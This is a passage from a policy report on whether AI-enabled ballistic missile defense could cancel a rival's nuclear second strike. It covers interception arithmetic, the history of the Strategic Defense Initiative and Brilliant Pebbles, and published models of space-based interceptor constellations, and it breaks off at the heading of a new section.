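# AI-enabled missile defense and the prospect of neutralizing nuclear retaliation

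## Second-strike deterrence and what a missile shield would have to stop

Ballistic missile defense aims to destroy missiles, or the warheads they release, before they reach their targets. The United States has pursued it for more than 65 years. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates the cost at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. Most of this was spent on defenses against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads more than 5,500 km. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national program, which his administration first called "Iron Dome for America" and soon renamed Golden Dome. Rapid progress in artificial intelligence has also raised the question of whether a state far ahead in AI could build a shield so good that a nuclear-armed rival could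 no longer retaliate.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) will not "rule the world" as long as its rivals keep a working nuclear deterrent. If AGI breaks that deterrent, they expect the threatened countries to take dangerous steps to save it, such as setting their arsenals to launch automatically.

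### Why surviving weapons matter more than totals

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already absorbed a nuclear attack. As long as two rivals can each deliver one, neither can start a nuclear war without inviting its own destruction. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a group that publishes research and interviews on global risks, that this ability to retaliate is the central pillar of deterrence.

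Second-strike deterrence depends on how many weapons would still work after an attack. A state with a thousand warheads in silos that its enemy can find and destroy may deter less than a state with one submarine that nobody can locate. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine has probably lost any meaningful victory. Nuclear powers therefore spend heavily on protecting their weapons by hardening silos, moving missiles around on trucks and hiding submarines in the deep ocean.

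China's history shows how few surviving weapons a government may think it needs. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese leaders judged their 1980s force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they then stopped producing weapons and the material for them, without trying to match the Soviet total.

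Lalwani lists three ways to cancel a rival's second strike. A state could destroy the weapons before launch, which is called a counterforce strike (or a "splendid first strike" if it destroys all of them). It could disable the command and communications networks that leaders use to decide on retaliation and order it. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch. This report is about interception, and the other two methods matter here mainly because they change how many warheads a shield would face. A shield that could never stop a full attack might be able to stop the missiles left after a first strike.

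### The flight of one missile

A missile fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in roughly 40 minutes. Its flight has three phases, and each presents the defender with a different problem.

A missile is easiest to see during the boost phase, while its rocket motors burn, because satellites can detect the bright exhaust plume. It also has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, an assessment by a science advocacy group, puts this phase at four to five minutes for liquid-fueled missiles and three for solid-fueled ones, and calculates that an interceptor has only about 100 to 200 seconds of it to reach its target. An interceptor on land, a ship or an aircraft would typically have to start within about 500 km of the collision point, fly at 5 km per second or more, and launch less than a minute after sensors detected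 the missile launch. This is hard even against North Korea, a small country with sea on two sides, and China has built about 320 new silos in desert fields far from any coast. Against launches from deep inside a large country, the main candidate is the space-based interceptor, a satellite that leaves its orbit to collide with the missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a defense needs several thousand to tens of thousands of these interceptors. No boost-phase system existed when the American Physical Society revised its study in February 2025.

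The midcourse phase begins when the last motor shuts down. For 20 to 30 minutes the warhead coasts through space at more than 7 km per second, together with the spent rocket stage, debris and any decoys the attacker has packed. This may give the defender time for more than one attempt. But in a vacuum a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender has to work out which object to hit. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs, works in this phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, each carrying a kill vehicle that homes in on the target and destroys it by collision. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so the entire stock covers about ten objects. The Navy's Aegis ships carry a smaller interceptor, the SM-3, that might add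 a second chance to hit the warhead.

The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 km up, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away lightweight decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor has to be very fast and based close to the target, so a terminal defense can protect a city or a military base but not a continent. The Army's THAAD system intercepts shorter-range missiles at this stage, and the Pentagon has considered upgrading it to try to intercept the much faster warheads of an ICBM.

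### The arsenals a shield would face

The most widely used public counts come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that combines official statements with satellite imagery. The table gives its estimates for 2026. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases.

| | Military stockpile | Deployed | For land-based ICBMs | For submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
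| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 892 | 704 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 409 | 72 |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0 | no estimate | no estimate |

The totals come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page they have since updated. The Russian breakdown comes from their *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) and counts only deployed warheads. The Chinese breakdown comes from their table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and counts every warhead they assign to a launcher, wherever China stores the warhead.

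Russia keeps its missiles in silos and on submarines ready to launch within minutes. New START, the treaty that capped Russian and American deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia has indicated that it will keep to the limits for now, but Kristensen and colleagues calculate that it could raise its deployed force by up to 60 percent by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles several years.

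China stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, suspect that China has so far made warheads for only about half of its new silos. The Pentagon expects the stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

The figure for North Korea is the least certain. The analysts think it has material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled about 60. In August 2026 Trump put the number at 57. *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that South Korea's defense minister gave a range of 80 to 120 a day later, then explained that he had taken it from a private institute. Only some of these weapons could reach the United States. The American Physical Society says North Korea has more than a dozen liquid-fueled ICBMs, as well as a newer solid-fueled type.

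### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of attacking warheads that get past the defense. Suppose 300 warheads are headed for the United States, less than two-thirds of the number China has made for its long-range missiles and less than a fifth of the number Russia keeps deployed. The defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, 600 in all, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so about 12 of the 300 warheads get through.

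The 80 percent figure is generous but has a published basis. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) reported that designers of the time expected 80 to 85 percent per shot, and thought this realistic for single warheads without countermeasures. In his model, a defense that stops any one warhead with probability K stops all W warheads with probability K^W, which is about 1 in 200,000 for K = 0.96 and W = 300.

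For a 90 percent chance that none of the 300 warheads arrives, K must be at least the 300th root of 0.9, or about 0.99965. Each warhead can therefore have at most about a 0.035 percent chance of getting through, or roughly one in 2,850. That is less than a hundredth of the leakage rate of the defense that let 12 through.

If shots failed independently, the defender could close the gap with 1,500 interceptors, since firing five at each warhead instead of two would cut leakage to 0.032 percent. But some failures are shared. If a radar loses a warhead, or a computer classifies it as a decoy, every interceptor meant for it is wasted. Wilkening puts shared failures into a separate term, the probability that the defense detects, tracks and correctly identifies the warhead. He thought that good sensors might achieve 95 percent against simple threats, and perhaps 99. At 95 percent, an average of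 15 of the 300 warheads get through however many interceptors the defender buys. At 99 percent, an average of three get through, and the chance of stopping them all is about 5 percent. Better sensing and identification would raise this probability, but cheap mass production, one of the things a lead in AI might bring, would not.

Decoys increase the number of interceptors a shield needs. If each of 300 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender faces 3,000 targets and needs 6,000 interceptors to fire two at each.

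The defender's best response is to build layers that intercept warheads in different phases of flight using different sensors, so that one mistake does not ruin every attempt. Three layers that each stop 90 percent of what reaches them let through one warhead in a thousand, and have about a 74 percent chance of stopping all 300. This is why most proposals for a national shield have several layers. The calculation holds only if each layer can stop 90 percent in a mass launch and the layers do not all depend on the same tracking data and command network.

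### Three goals under one name

Much of the argument over missile defense is between people who have different goals in mind.

The most modest goal for a missile shield is to stop a few missiles. This was official American policy for decades. A 1999 law aimed at "limited" attacks, such as a handful of missiles from North Korea or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Wilkening records a design requirement from that period for attacks of 4 to 20 warheads. *How Much Ballistic Missile Defense Is Enough?*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, concluded that 100 interceptors should be able to handle 10 to 20 apparent warheads. The odds are much better at this scale. If a defender takes four independent shots at each of ten warheads, and each shot has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all ten is 98 percent. Even so, the American Physical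 Society judged existing systems poor against one to ten North Korean ICBMs and expected them to stay so for 15 years, chiefly because of countermeasures. The need for such a defense is also growing. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes a US defense official's testimony in April that the country's nuclear forces are "increasingly capable of targeting the U.S. Homeland."

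Supporters of Golden Dome have a strong case when they argue from the broader aim of limiting damage. Kari Bingen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues, in a January 2026 commentary summarized by Asia Times, that the program should reduce the harm from an attack and complicate an enemy's planning, and that it should not be judged by whether it protects perfectly. The defense that let 12 of 300 warheads through also stopped 288. A single warhead over a large city might kill a million people, so if a nuclear war happened anyway, even a leaky shield could save an enormous number of lives. An attacker also could not know which of its warheads would get through, so it could not count on a small attack meant to intimidate.

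A missile shield would cancel retaliation only if the defended state's leaders were confident, before any war, that almost nothing would reach them, and the rival's leaders believed it too. There is no formula for how many warheads a government would accept, but 12 is too many if Mao's standard of four is any guide. In 2016 Congress struck the word "limited" from the law, which opened the way to defenses against the full Russian and Chinese forces. The Pentagon's 2022 review still relied on nuclear deterrence against both. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that even a $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large attack by either country.

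Russia could also retaliate without ballistic missiles. It has about 200 warheads at bomber bases, and it is developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. An article in War on the Rocks notes that space-based interceptors would be useless against weapons that stay in the atmosphere or underwater. To stop a Russian second strike, a state would need a near-perfect missile shield and separate defenses against all of these other weapons.

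### Why Iron Dome is a poor guide

Israel's Iron Dome, after which Golden Dome was first named, has an easier task than a national shield against ICBMs would, though its success has persuaded many people that such a shield must be feasible. Israel built Iron Dome to stop artillery shells and simple rockets that fly 7 to 70 km at about 1 km per second. An ICBM warhead travels more than a hundred times as far and seven times as fast. Iron Dome's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are ineffective, and destroy targets by exploding nearby and spraying them with fragments. A midcourse interceptor has to pick out a warhead about a meter long from everything around it in space and hit it directly. Israel's larger systems for longer-range missiles also had an easier task against Iran in 2024, because they were protecting a small area from medium-range missiles without countermeasures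 (Fetter and Wright, 2025).

The consequences of a miss differ even more. The rockets Iron Dome was designed to stop carry the equivalent of about 10 kg of TNT, and a nuclear warhead can be a million times as powerful or more. Israel can tolerate a system that is said to disable 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages. Against 300 nuclear warheads, a system with the same success rate would let 30 to 60 through.

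## The historical record: the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) cost about $30 billion over ten years and never put a defense against long-range missiles into service. It is the closest precedent for the hope that a technical breakthrough could defeat ballistic missiles. It also prompted the first serious argument over whether anyone could trust computers to run such a defense.

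Reagan acted partly out of concern for the American second strike. Baucom (2004) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* that some analysts in the early 1980s expected the Soviet Union to gain the ability to cripple American nuclear forces while keeping enough weapons to destroy American cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended more emphasis on missile defense a month before the speech.

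Reagan's March 1983 speech named no particular technology. A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, surveyed the candidate technologies and concluded that they justified a large research program. In April 1984 the Pentagon chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson. In January 1985 a White House pamphlet described the program's purpose more cautiously, as gathering the knowledge that a later president and Congress would need to decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything.

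### Beam weapons

Lasers and particle beams attracted the most attention at first. A laser beam crosses 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, so lasers seemed fast enough to destroy missiles during the short boost phase. A large Soviet missile carried about ten warheads, and destroying it in this phase would destroy them all.

The most exotic candidate was the X-ray laser, developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Its designers wanted to surround a nuclear bomb with thin metal rods. The exploding bomb would turn the rods into hot plasma, and in the instant before they flew apart, each would emit a pulse of X-rays along its length, toward a missile. Because a bomb packs so much energy into so little weight, the defender could launch the device when an attack began instead of keeping it in orbit.

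In April 1987 a group of laser and accelerator physicists, several from military and weapons laboratories, published the most thorough public assessment of these ideas, the American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. The table compares what each weapon had achieved with what the group thought it still needed.

| Weapon | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
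|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | more than 200 kW | at least 100 times the power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kW | at least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet) | about 10 kJ per pulse | at least 10,000 times the pulse energy |
| Free-electron laser at 1 micrometer | peak power of about 1 MW | 100,000 to 1 million times the peak power |
| Neutral particle beam | separate components only | 100 times the voltage and 100 times the operating time, at full current |
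| Electron beam against boosters | guided over 95 meters | 10 times the voltage, 100 times the pulse length, 1,000 times the average power |

The table omits the X-ray laser because the physicists could not give a figure for it. Researchers had shown that a nuclear explosion could drive one, but not that it could ever be a useful weapon. The atmosphere would also stop it from hitting anything below about 80 km.

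Besides more power, a laser on the ground would need a mirror with 10,000 or more computer-driven adjusters to correct for turbulence in the air, and experimenters had managed fewer than 100. It would also need clear skies. The group calculated that five sites in different climates would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one was usable, which implies that clouds would block each site about 30 percent of the time. The large mirrors in space would be easy to damage with a laser. All these improvements had to work together in one system, while the attacker's countermeasures might need much smaller advances.

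The physicists wrote that nobody had enough information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and that getting it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" even in the best of circumstances. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization replied within weeks. Its *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) argued that the study had raised basically no new issues and contained no analysis to support the ten-year estimate. *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed to a particle accelerator that had performed much better than expected. In *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (1987), Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory and the study's two chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel, argued over whether the estimate was too pessimistic.

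Ten years later, no country had a beam weapon that could stop an intercontinental missile, which supported the physicists' assessment. The SDI office had already begun shifting from beams to interceptors that collide with their targets. According to Baucom, it was becoming clear by 1984 that beams were too immature and too expensive for an early defense. But the physicists had objected mostly that beam weapons fell short of the required performance and relied on untested concepts. Only a few of their objections concerned fixed limits, such as the absorption of X-rays by air. Much faster research, which some people expect from AI, could in principle overcome the shortfalls in performance and testing.

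### The Reykjavik summit

The program affected diplomacy well before anyone knew whether it could work. In October 1986 Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Over two days they came close to agreeing to eliminate their ballistic missiles within ten years, and talked about giving up nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research and testing to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused, although he offered to share the finished defense, and the summit ended without an agreement.

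Six months later the physicists reported that nobody could yet judge whether the program's beam weapons were feasible. Reagan and Gorbachev had let one of the most sweeping disarmament proposals of the Cold War fail over a shield that existed only as research. In 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also limit SDI, and that December the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate those missiles.

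### The dispute over software

Any version of SDI needed "battle management" software to detect an attack, track every object, separate warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check whether each shot had worked. In 1985 the SDI office convened a panel of computer scientists to study the problem. One of them, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June. He had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons work.

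*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe a traditional analog device, so a small change in its input causes a small change in its output, and an engineer who has tested it at several points can trust it in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and no such guarantee, so it can work on a million inputs and fail on the next. Programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They release it when the rate of new errors has slowed to a tolerable level, then repair it in use. Parnas recalled, for example, that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

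He then argued that this process would be impossible for a missile shield. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about warheads and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. They could not know which satellites and communication links would survive the opening attack, or how much computing the battle would demand. They could never test the whole system under realistic conditions, and the war would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the software would work, so nuclear weapons would "remain a potent threat." He did not conclude that the software would certainly fail.

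People were already proposing AI as a solution. Gozzo (1985), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command*, an Air Force master's thesis, evaluated AI techniques for battle management. Parnas devoted a separate essay to AI. Most practical AI then consisted of rules of thumb that programmers collected from human experts. He found such rules inconsistent and incomplete, and thought that programs built by adding a rule for every new failure were even less trustworthy than ordinary ones. He also asked which experts the programmers would consult, since no human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proof could not solve the problem either. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which no one could write reliably for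 a missile shield.

The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that large programs always contain errors, that AI and proofs of program correctness would not be enough by themselves, and that only a war could test a complete defense. The group blamed the designs for much of the difficulty. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra costing less than 5 percent of the total. Their designs depended on close coordination of the whole system, which made the software extremely complex and impossible to test adequately.

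The panel proposed dividing the defense into small "battle groups" of satellites that could fight independently, with central command still controlling permission to fire. In the panel's preliminary simulations, satellites that each chose their own boost-phase targets needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. In return, engineers could test one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform.

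The panel compared this to how planners estimate the reliability of nuclear missiles. No one has tested an all-out nuclear attack, but planners expect a type of missile that hits its target in 16 of 20 trials to do about as well in war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made a similar case for many small computers running separate programs.

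Using independent battle groups was a good answer to the worry that one bug could bring down the entire shield, but a weaker answer to the worry about unknown targets. If every battle group runs the same software and the enemy finds a decoy that the software cannot recognize, all the groups fail together, even if their computers are independent, and extra interceptors cannot fix that. The Eastport Study Group suggested having different companies build different parts, which would help only if their programs failed in different ways. It also conceded that some midcourse coordination was worth keeping, and that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

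Parnas argued mainly that nobody could know what the SDI software should be verified against. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law.

The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally. The Eastport panel thought the first systems would mainly make a Soviet attack harder to plan, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect. It hoped that a system in the period from 2000 to 2010 could leave Soviet planners unable to count on a successful attack. A defense could meet that standard without giving its owner enough confidence to ignore a rival's retaliation.

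### What still holds for learned systems

Modern AI systems learn from examples, whereas the programs Parnas criticized followed rules written by people. This removes some of his objections. A learned classifier does not need a human expert who can already do the task. AI systems also now write working software from ordinary descriptions, which Parnas did not expect automatic programming to do. Programs much longer than 500 lines have now been proved correct. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code.

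David Parnas's objection that the defense would face unknown targets still applies almost entirely to AI. A learned system needs examples, and the ones that matter are the enemy's actual warheads and decoys as they would appear in an attack. A rival can keep these secret and change them after the defender has trained its system. Engineers can generate many artificial examples, but those rely on guesses about what the enemy will do. A proof that a classifier works has the same limitation, because it depends on a definition of a decoy that the enemy's decoys may not fit.

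Parnas's point about continuity is harder to apply to neural networks. They consist mostly of continuous functions, so in a narrow sense they are more like his analog devices than his software. But researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a completely different answer, so engineers still cannot test a network at a few points and trust it everywhere in between. Parnas's complaint about rule-based AI, that "one never knows when the program will fail," applies at least as well to a large network whose workings its designers do not fully understand.

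AI might most weaken the objection that no one could repair the software during the battle. A fast enough system could detect in the first minutes of an attack that its interceptors were hitting decoy balloons, identify the cause, and correct itself while the remaining warheads were still coasting. No programmer in 1985 could have done this. Such corrections might stop more warheads, but they would add less to the defender's confidence before an attack, because nobody would have tested them.

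### Brilliant Pebbles

The SDI office eventually took decentralization further than the Eastport panel had, but its first deployment plan put interceptors in large "garage" satellites. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved that plan in September 1987. A single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all the interceptors in it. Baucom reports that cost estimates for this first phase rose from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion by April 1988.

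Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, proposed interceptors that would each orbit alone instead of in shared garages. Each would have its own sensors and computer, and a protective "life jacket" would supply power and communications. Wood said that these Brilliant Pebbles would carry enough information about battle tactics to do their job without outside supervision, and that the problem of testing a complex system would become manageable or vanish. In 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* described the interceptors as three feet long and 100 pounds, with a computer the size of a deck of cards that had the capacity of a Cray supercomputer.

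Official reviewers mostly liked Brilliant Pebbles. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no obvious technological "show-stopper" in 1989. Like the Eastport panel, it thought that an uncoordinated system would need extra interceptors, but that these would probably cost less than a central battle manager, which would also be hard to defend. It warned, however, that commercial electronics might not survive nearby nuclear explosions and that some countermeasures posed a serious threat. The Defense Science Board, another advisory body, found no fundamental flaws. A joint cost review estimated the first phase at $55 billion with Brilliant Pebbles and $69 billion with the garages.

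Wood had also made target recognition fairly easy for his interceptors by restricting them to the early part of a missile's flight, when they could readily find the target and would not face midcourse decoys. In March 1990 Henry Cooper, who soon took over the SDI office, recommended that the Pentagon consider using them in midcourse as well, but acknowledged that telling warheads from decoys there was "a very difficult problem." The favorable reviews therefore provide little evidence about whether an autonomous weapon could have told them apart.

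The expected price per interceptor also changed. Wood hoped mass production would bring it down to $100,000. By 1989 Pentagon officials were saying less than $500,000. Cooper later gave a figure of $11 billion for 1,000 interceptors, or $11 million for each place in the constellation, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement. These figures cover different things, but the gap shows that hardware was a small part of the total cost. Abrahamson nevertheless believed Brilliant Pebbles could be cheap enough to meet the rule set by Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze, which required that adding to a defense cost less than adding the offense needed to overcome it.

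In 1990, plans called for about 4,600 interceptors, and physicists disputed whether that would be enough. Testing lagged behind the plans.

- On 25 August 1990 a rocket from Wallops Island, Virginia, carried the first set of sensors into space to practice tracking a burning rocket motor. A bolt fired too early, part of the nose covering tore out the radio equipment, and the engineers lost their data 81 seconds into the flight.
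- After the second flight, in 1991, the SDI office announced that the test had been 90 percent successful. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the SDI office had lowered the technical goals without disclosing it. By the original goals, the claim was significantly overstated.
- A test in 1992 failed as well. Stein and colleagues note that it would have tried out an interceptor with a speed of 2 km per second, while the main proposals and most studies assumed 6.

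The auditors also reviewed seven interceptor flights from across SDI, five of which officials had called successes, and found what the Carnegie Endowment (2000) describes as a pattern of misleading claims. In 1991 they had suggested that Congress withhold money for the next stage of Brilliant Pebbles until flight tests showed the concept was feasible, unless the president's schedule justified proceeding sooner. Meanwhile, the SDI office was estimating the system's effectiveness with computer simulations of more than 40 hypothetical attacks, using many assumptions that no test had confirmed.

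As the Cold War ended, the program's purpose changed from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against small or accidental ones, under a plan President George H. W. Bush adopted in 1991 called Global Protection Against Limited Strikes. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) records that this change cut the requirement to about 1,000 interceptors. Many in Congress opposed weapons in space, partly because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited them. In January 1993 the Pentagon reduced Brilliant Pebbles to a technology demonstration, and in May the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Congress gave Brilliant Pebbles $35 million of the $640 million the Pentagon had requested for 1994. The two contractors received orders to stop work in December 1993.

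### What the money bought

Brilliant Pebbles had cost nearly $1.1 billion since October 1989, less than 4 percent of SDI's total. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that officials had managed it well and attributed the cancellation mainly to the budget cut. Supporters can fairly say that politics ended the project before its most important tests, which the contractors had scheduled for 1994 and 1995. Cooper believed that, with full funding and no treaty, the first interceptors could have begun operating in 1996, although no Brilliant Pebble had hit a missile after several years of work.

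Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, concedes that the United States stopped far short of Reagan's goal, and blames changing priorities and unsteady funding under both parties. He also credits SDI with great technological advances. Its work on collision interceptors led to the weapons the United States now uses against long-range missiles, and a miniature kill vehicle of the same period became the basis of the Navy's SM-3. The inspectors thought that the seekers, small thrusters, computers and laser communications from Brilliant Pebbles could be useful in other missiles and satellites. Stein and colleagues regard Golden Dome's space-based interceptors as more or less the same concept as Brilliant Pebbles. They point out that launch costs, an obstacle at the time, have since fallen drastically, and that one company now operates more than 10,000 satellites.

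The best-known product of the work was Clementine, a small probe that the Pentagon launched in January 1994 to test lightweight sensors and other components from missile defense research. It spent more than two months in orbit around the Moon and took about 1.8 million pictures, which gave scientists their first nearly complete digital map of the surface. Its controllers then planned to send it past an asteroid, but on 7 May a fault in one of its computers made a thruster fire until the fuel was gone, and they had to abandon the visit.

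## Physical models of interception from orbit

Because no country has deployed a space-based interceptor, estimates of what such weapons could do come from calculation. The calculations require little more than geometry and rocket physics, so outsiders can check them and see which parts of the problem better computing would change.

### Why the interceptors have to be in orbit

Interceptors on ships or aircraft might get close enough to North Korea's launch sites, but even Iran is too large for most of these schemes. In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams and Dahlgren (2022) cite a 2003 American Physical Society finding that catching an Iranian solid-fueled ICBM would require at least a 10 km per second interceptor in the Caspian Sea, which would weigh about 66 tons. Against Russia and China, Williams and Dahlgren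 see no alternative to satellites.

Satellites close enough to intercept missiles cannot stay above a fixed spot, because that requires an altitude of about 36,000 km. A satellite at 300 km travels at about 7.7 km per second. If its interceptor can reach any missile within 600 km, a given missile field stays within reach for at most about two and a half minutes. The satellite then usually takes many hours to return, because the Earth turns beneath its orbit. Keeping the field covered therefore requires other satellites close behind it and on neighboring orbits.

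The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given launch. In *SDI*, Canavan (1990) expected about 20 percent of interceptors to be in range of a mass Soviet launch in the near term, a ratio of five. For 2026 missiles, the ratio ranges from hundreds to thousands.

### Counting the satellites

In April 1990, Canavan and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, published a simple method in *Nature* for calculating how large a constellation must be. Stein and colleagues apply it to current arsenals.

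The method starts with time. An attacking missile burns for t_b seconds. The defender spends the release time, t_r, detecting the launch, judging whether it is a threat, choosing an interceptor and sending the order. The interceptor then has t_b − t_r seconds to fly. At speed v, it can reach anything within v × (t_b − t_r). If the missiles come from a field instead of a single point, satellites slightly farther away can still reach some of them, so the model adds the radius of the field, R_p:

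r = R_p + v × (t_b − t_r)

Each satellite guards a disc of radius r, with an area of πr². The constellation has to cover the band of the Earth between latitude L north and latitude L south, whose area is 4πR² sin(L), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Dividing the area of the band by the area of a disc gives the number of satellites that keeps one within reach on average. If the attacker launches m missiles together, the defender needs m times as many:

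N = 4 × m × R² × sin(L) / r²

Doubling the number of missiles therefore doubles the constellation, while halving the interceptor's reach quadruples it. Dividing N by m gives the absentee ratio.

Canavan and Teller thought their approximation agreed with near-exact solutions to within 10 to 20 percent. It assumes one interceptor per missile and no misses, so a defender who wants two shots at each missile needs twice as many satellites. It also assumes the satellites are evenly spread, although real orbits concentrate them near the northern and southern edges of the latitude band they cover.

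Stein and colleagues use as a test case a North Korean missile base disguised as a golf course, which became public in March 2025. They judge that it could hold four mobile launchers, firing from pads clustered within about a third of a kilometer. To show how much burn time matters, they imagine a missile that burns for only 100 seconds, much less than North Korea's present ones. If a 4 km per second interceptor is released after 30 seconds, its reach, r, is about 280 km. With the country's northern edge at 42.9 degrees latitude, the number of satellites needed, N, is about 5,600, or 1,400 for each launcher. If the missile burned for 170 seconds, as the solid-fueled Hwasong-18 reportedly does, about 1,400 satellites would be enough for all four launchers.

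### The argument over burn time

Canavan and Teller's optimism in 1990 rested heavily on their assumption that the Soviet SS-18, a liquid-fueled missile with ten warheads, took about 600 seconds from launch to the release of its last warhead. They calculated that, with interceptors flying at 6 km per second, adding to the defense would cost less than adding to the offense, and they proposed a trial constellation of 100 Brilliant Pebbles for $1 billion.

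Richard Garwin, a physicist and critic of the program, replied in the same journal that the Soviet Union already had faster missiles. He put the burn time of the SS-25, a mobile solid-fueled missile, at 180 seconds. He also argued that a single-warhead missile could burn out in 100 seconds if its builders accepted about 5 percent more weight.

Later evidence favored Garwin. Russian data for a satellite launcher based on the SS-25 gave a burn time of 186 seconds. Stein and colleagues use the published details of another launcher, which has the SS-18's first two stages, to calculate that the SS-18 burns for only 245 to 264 seconds. With a release time of 30 seconds, reducing the assumed burn time from 600 seconds to 245 cuts the interceptor's flight from 570 seconds to 215 and makes the constellation about seven times as large.

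Canavan and Teller had included the time after burnout in the window for interception. During this time, a small upper stage called the bus places warheads one by one on separate paths, so hitting the bus stops fewer warheads the later it happens. An interceptor that arrived after 595 seconds would be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads, and the tenth would probably still land somewhere in the United States. The Defense Science Board has used 100 seconds after burnout as the latest useful time for an intercept. Even that may be too late, since some missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout (Wright 2026, *Space-based Missile Defense*).

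The larger of the two silo fields planned for Sarmat, the SS-18's successor, has 34 silos. If Sarmat also burns for 245 seconds, the formula gives about 5,500 satellites for hitting every missile before burnout and about 2,600 for hitting every missile in the 100 seconds after burnout. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller constellation would let most of the warheads through.

Canavan expected burn times to shorten. He wrote that faster missiles in more compact launch areas could cut the interceptors' effectiveness tenfold by the "midterm." He proposed making each interceptor ten times cheaper, which he described as the aim of Brilliant Pebbles research. On this view, a large absentee ratio is tolerable as long as the price of an interceptor falls as fast as its chance of being in the right place.

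### A field of 110 silos

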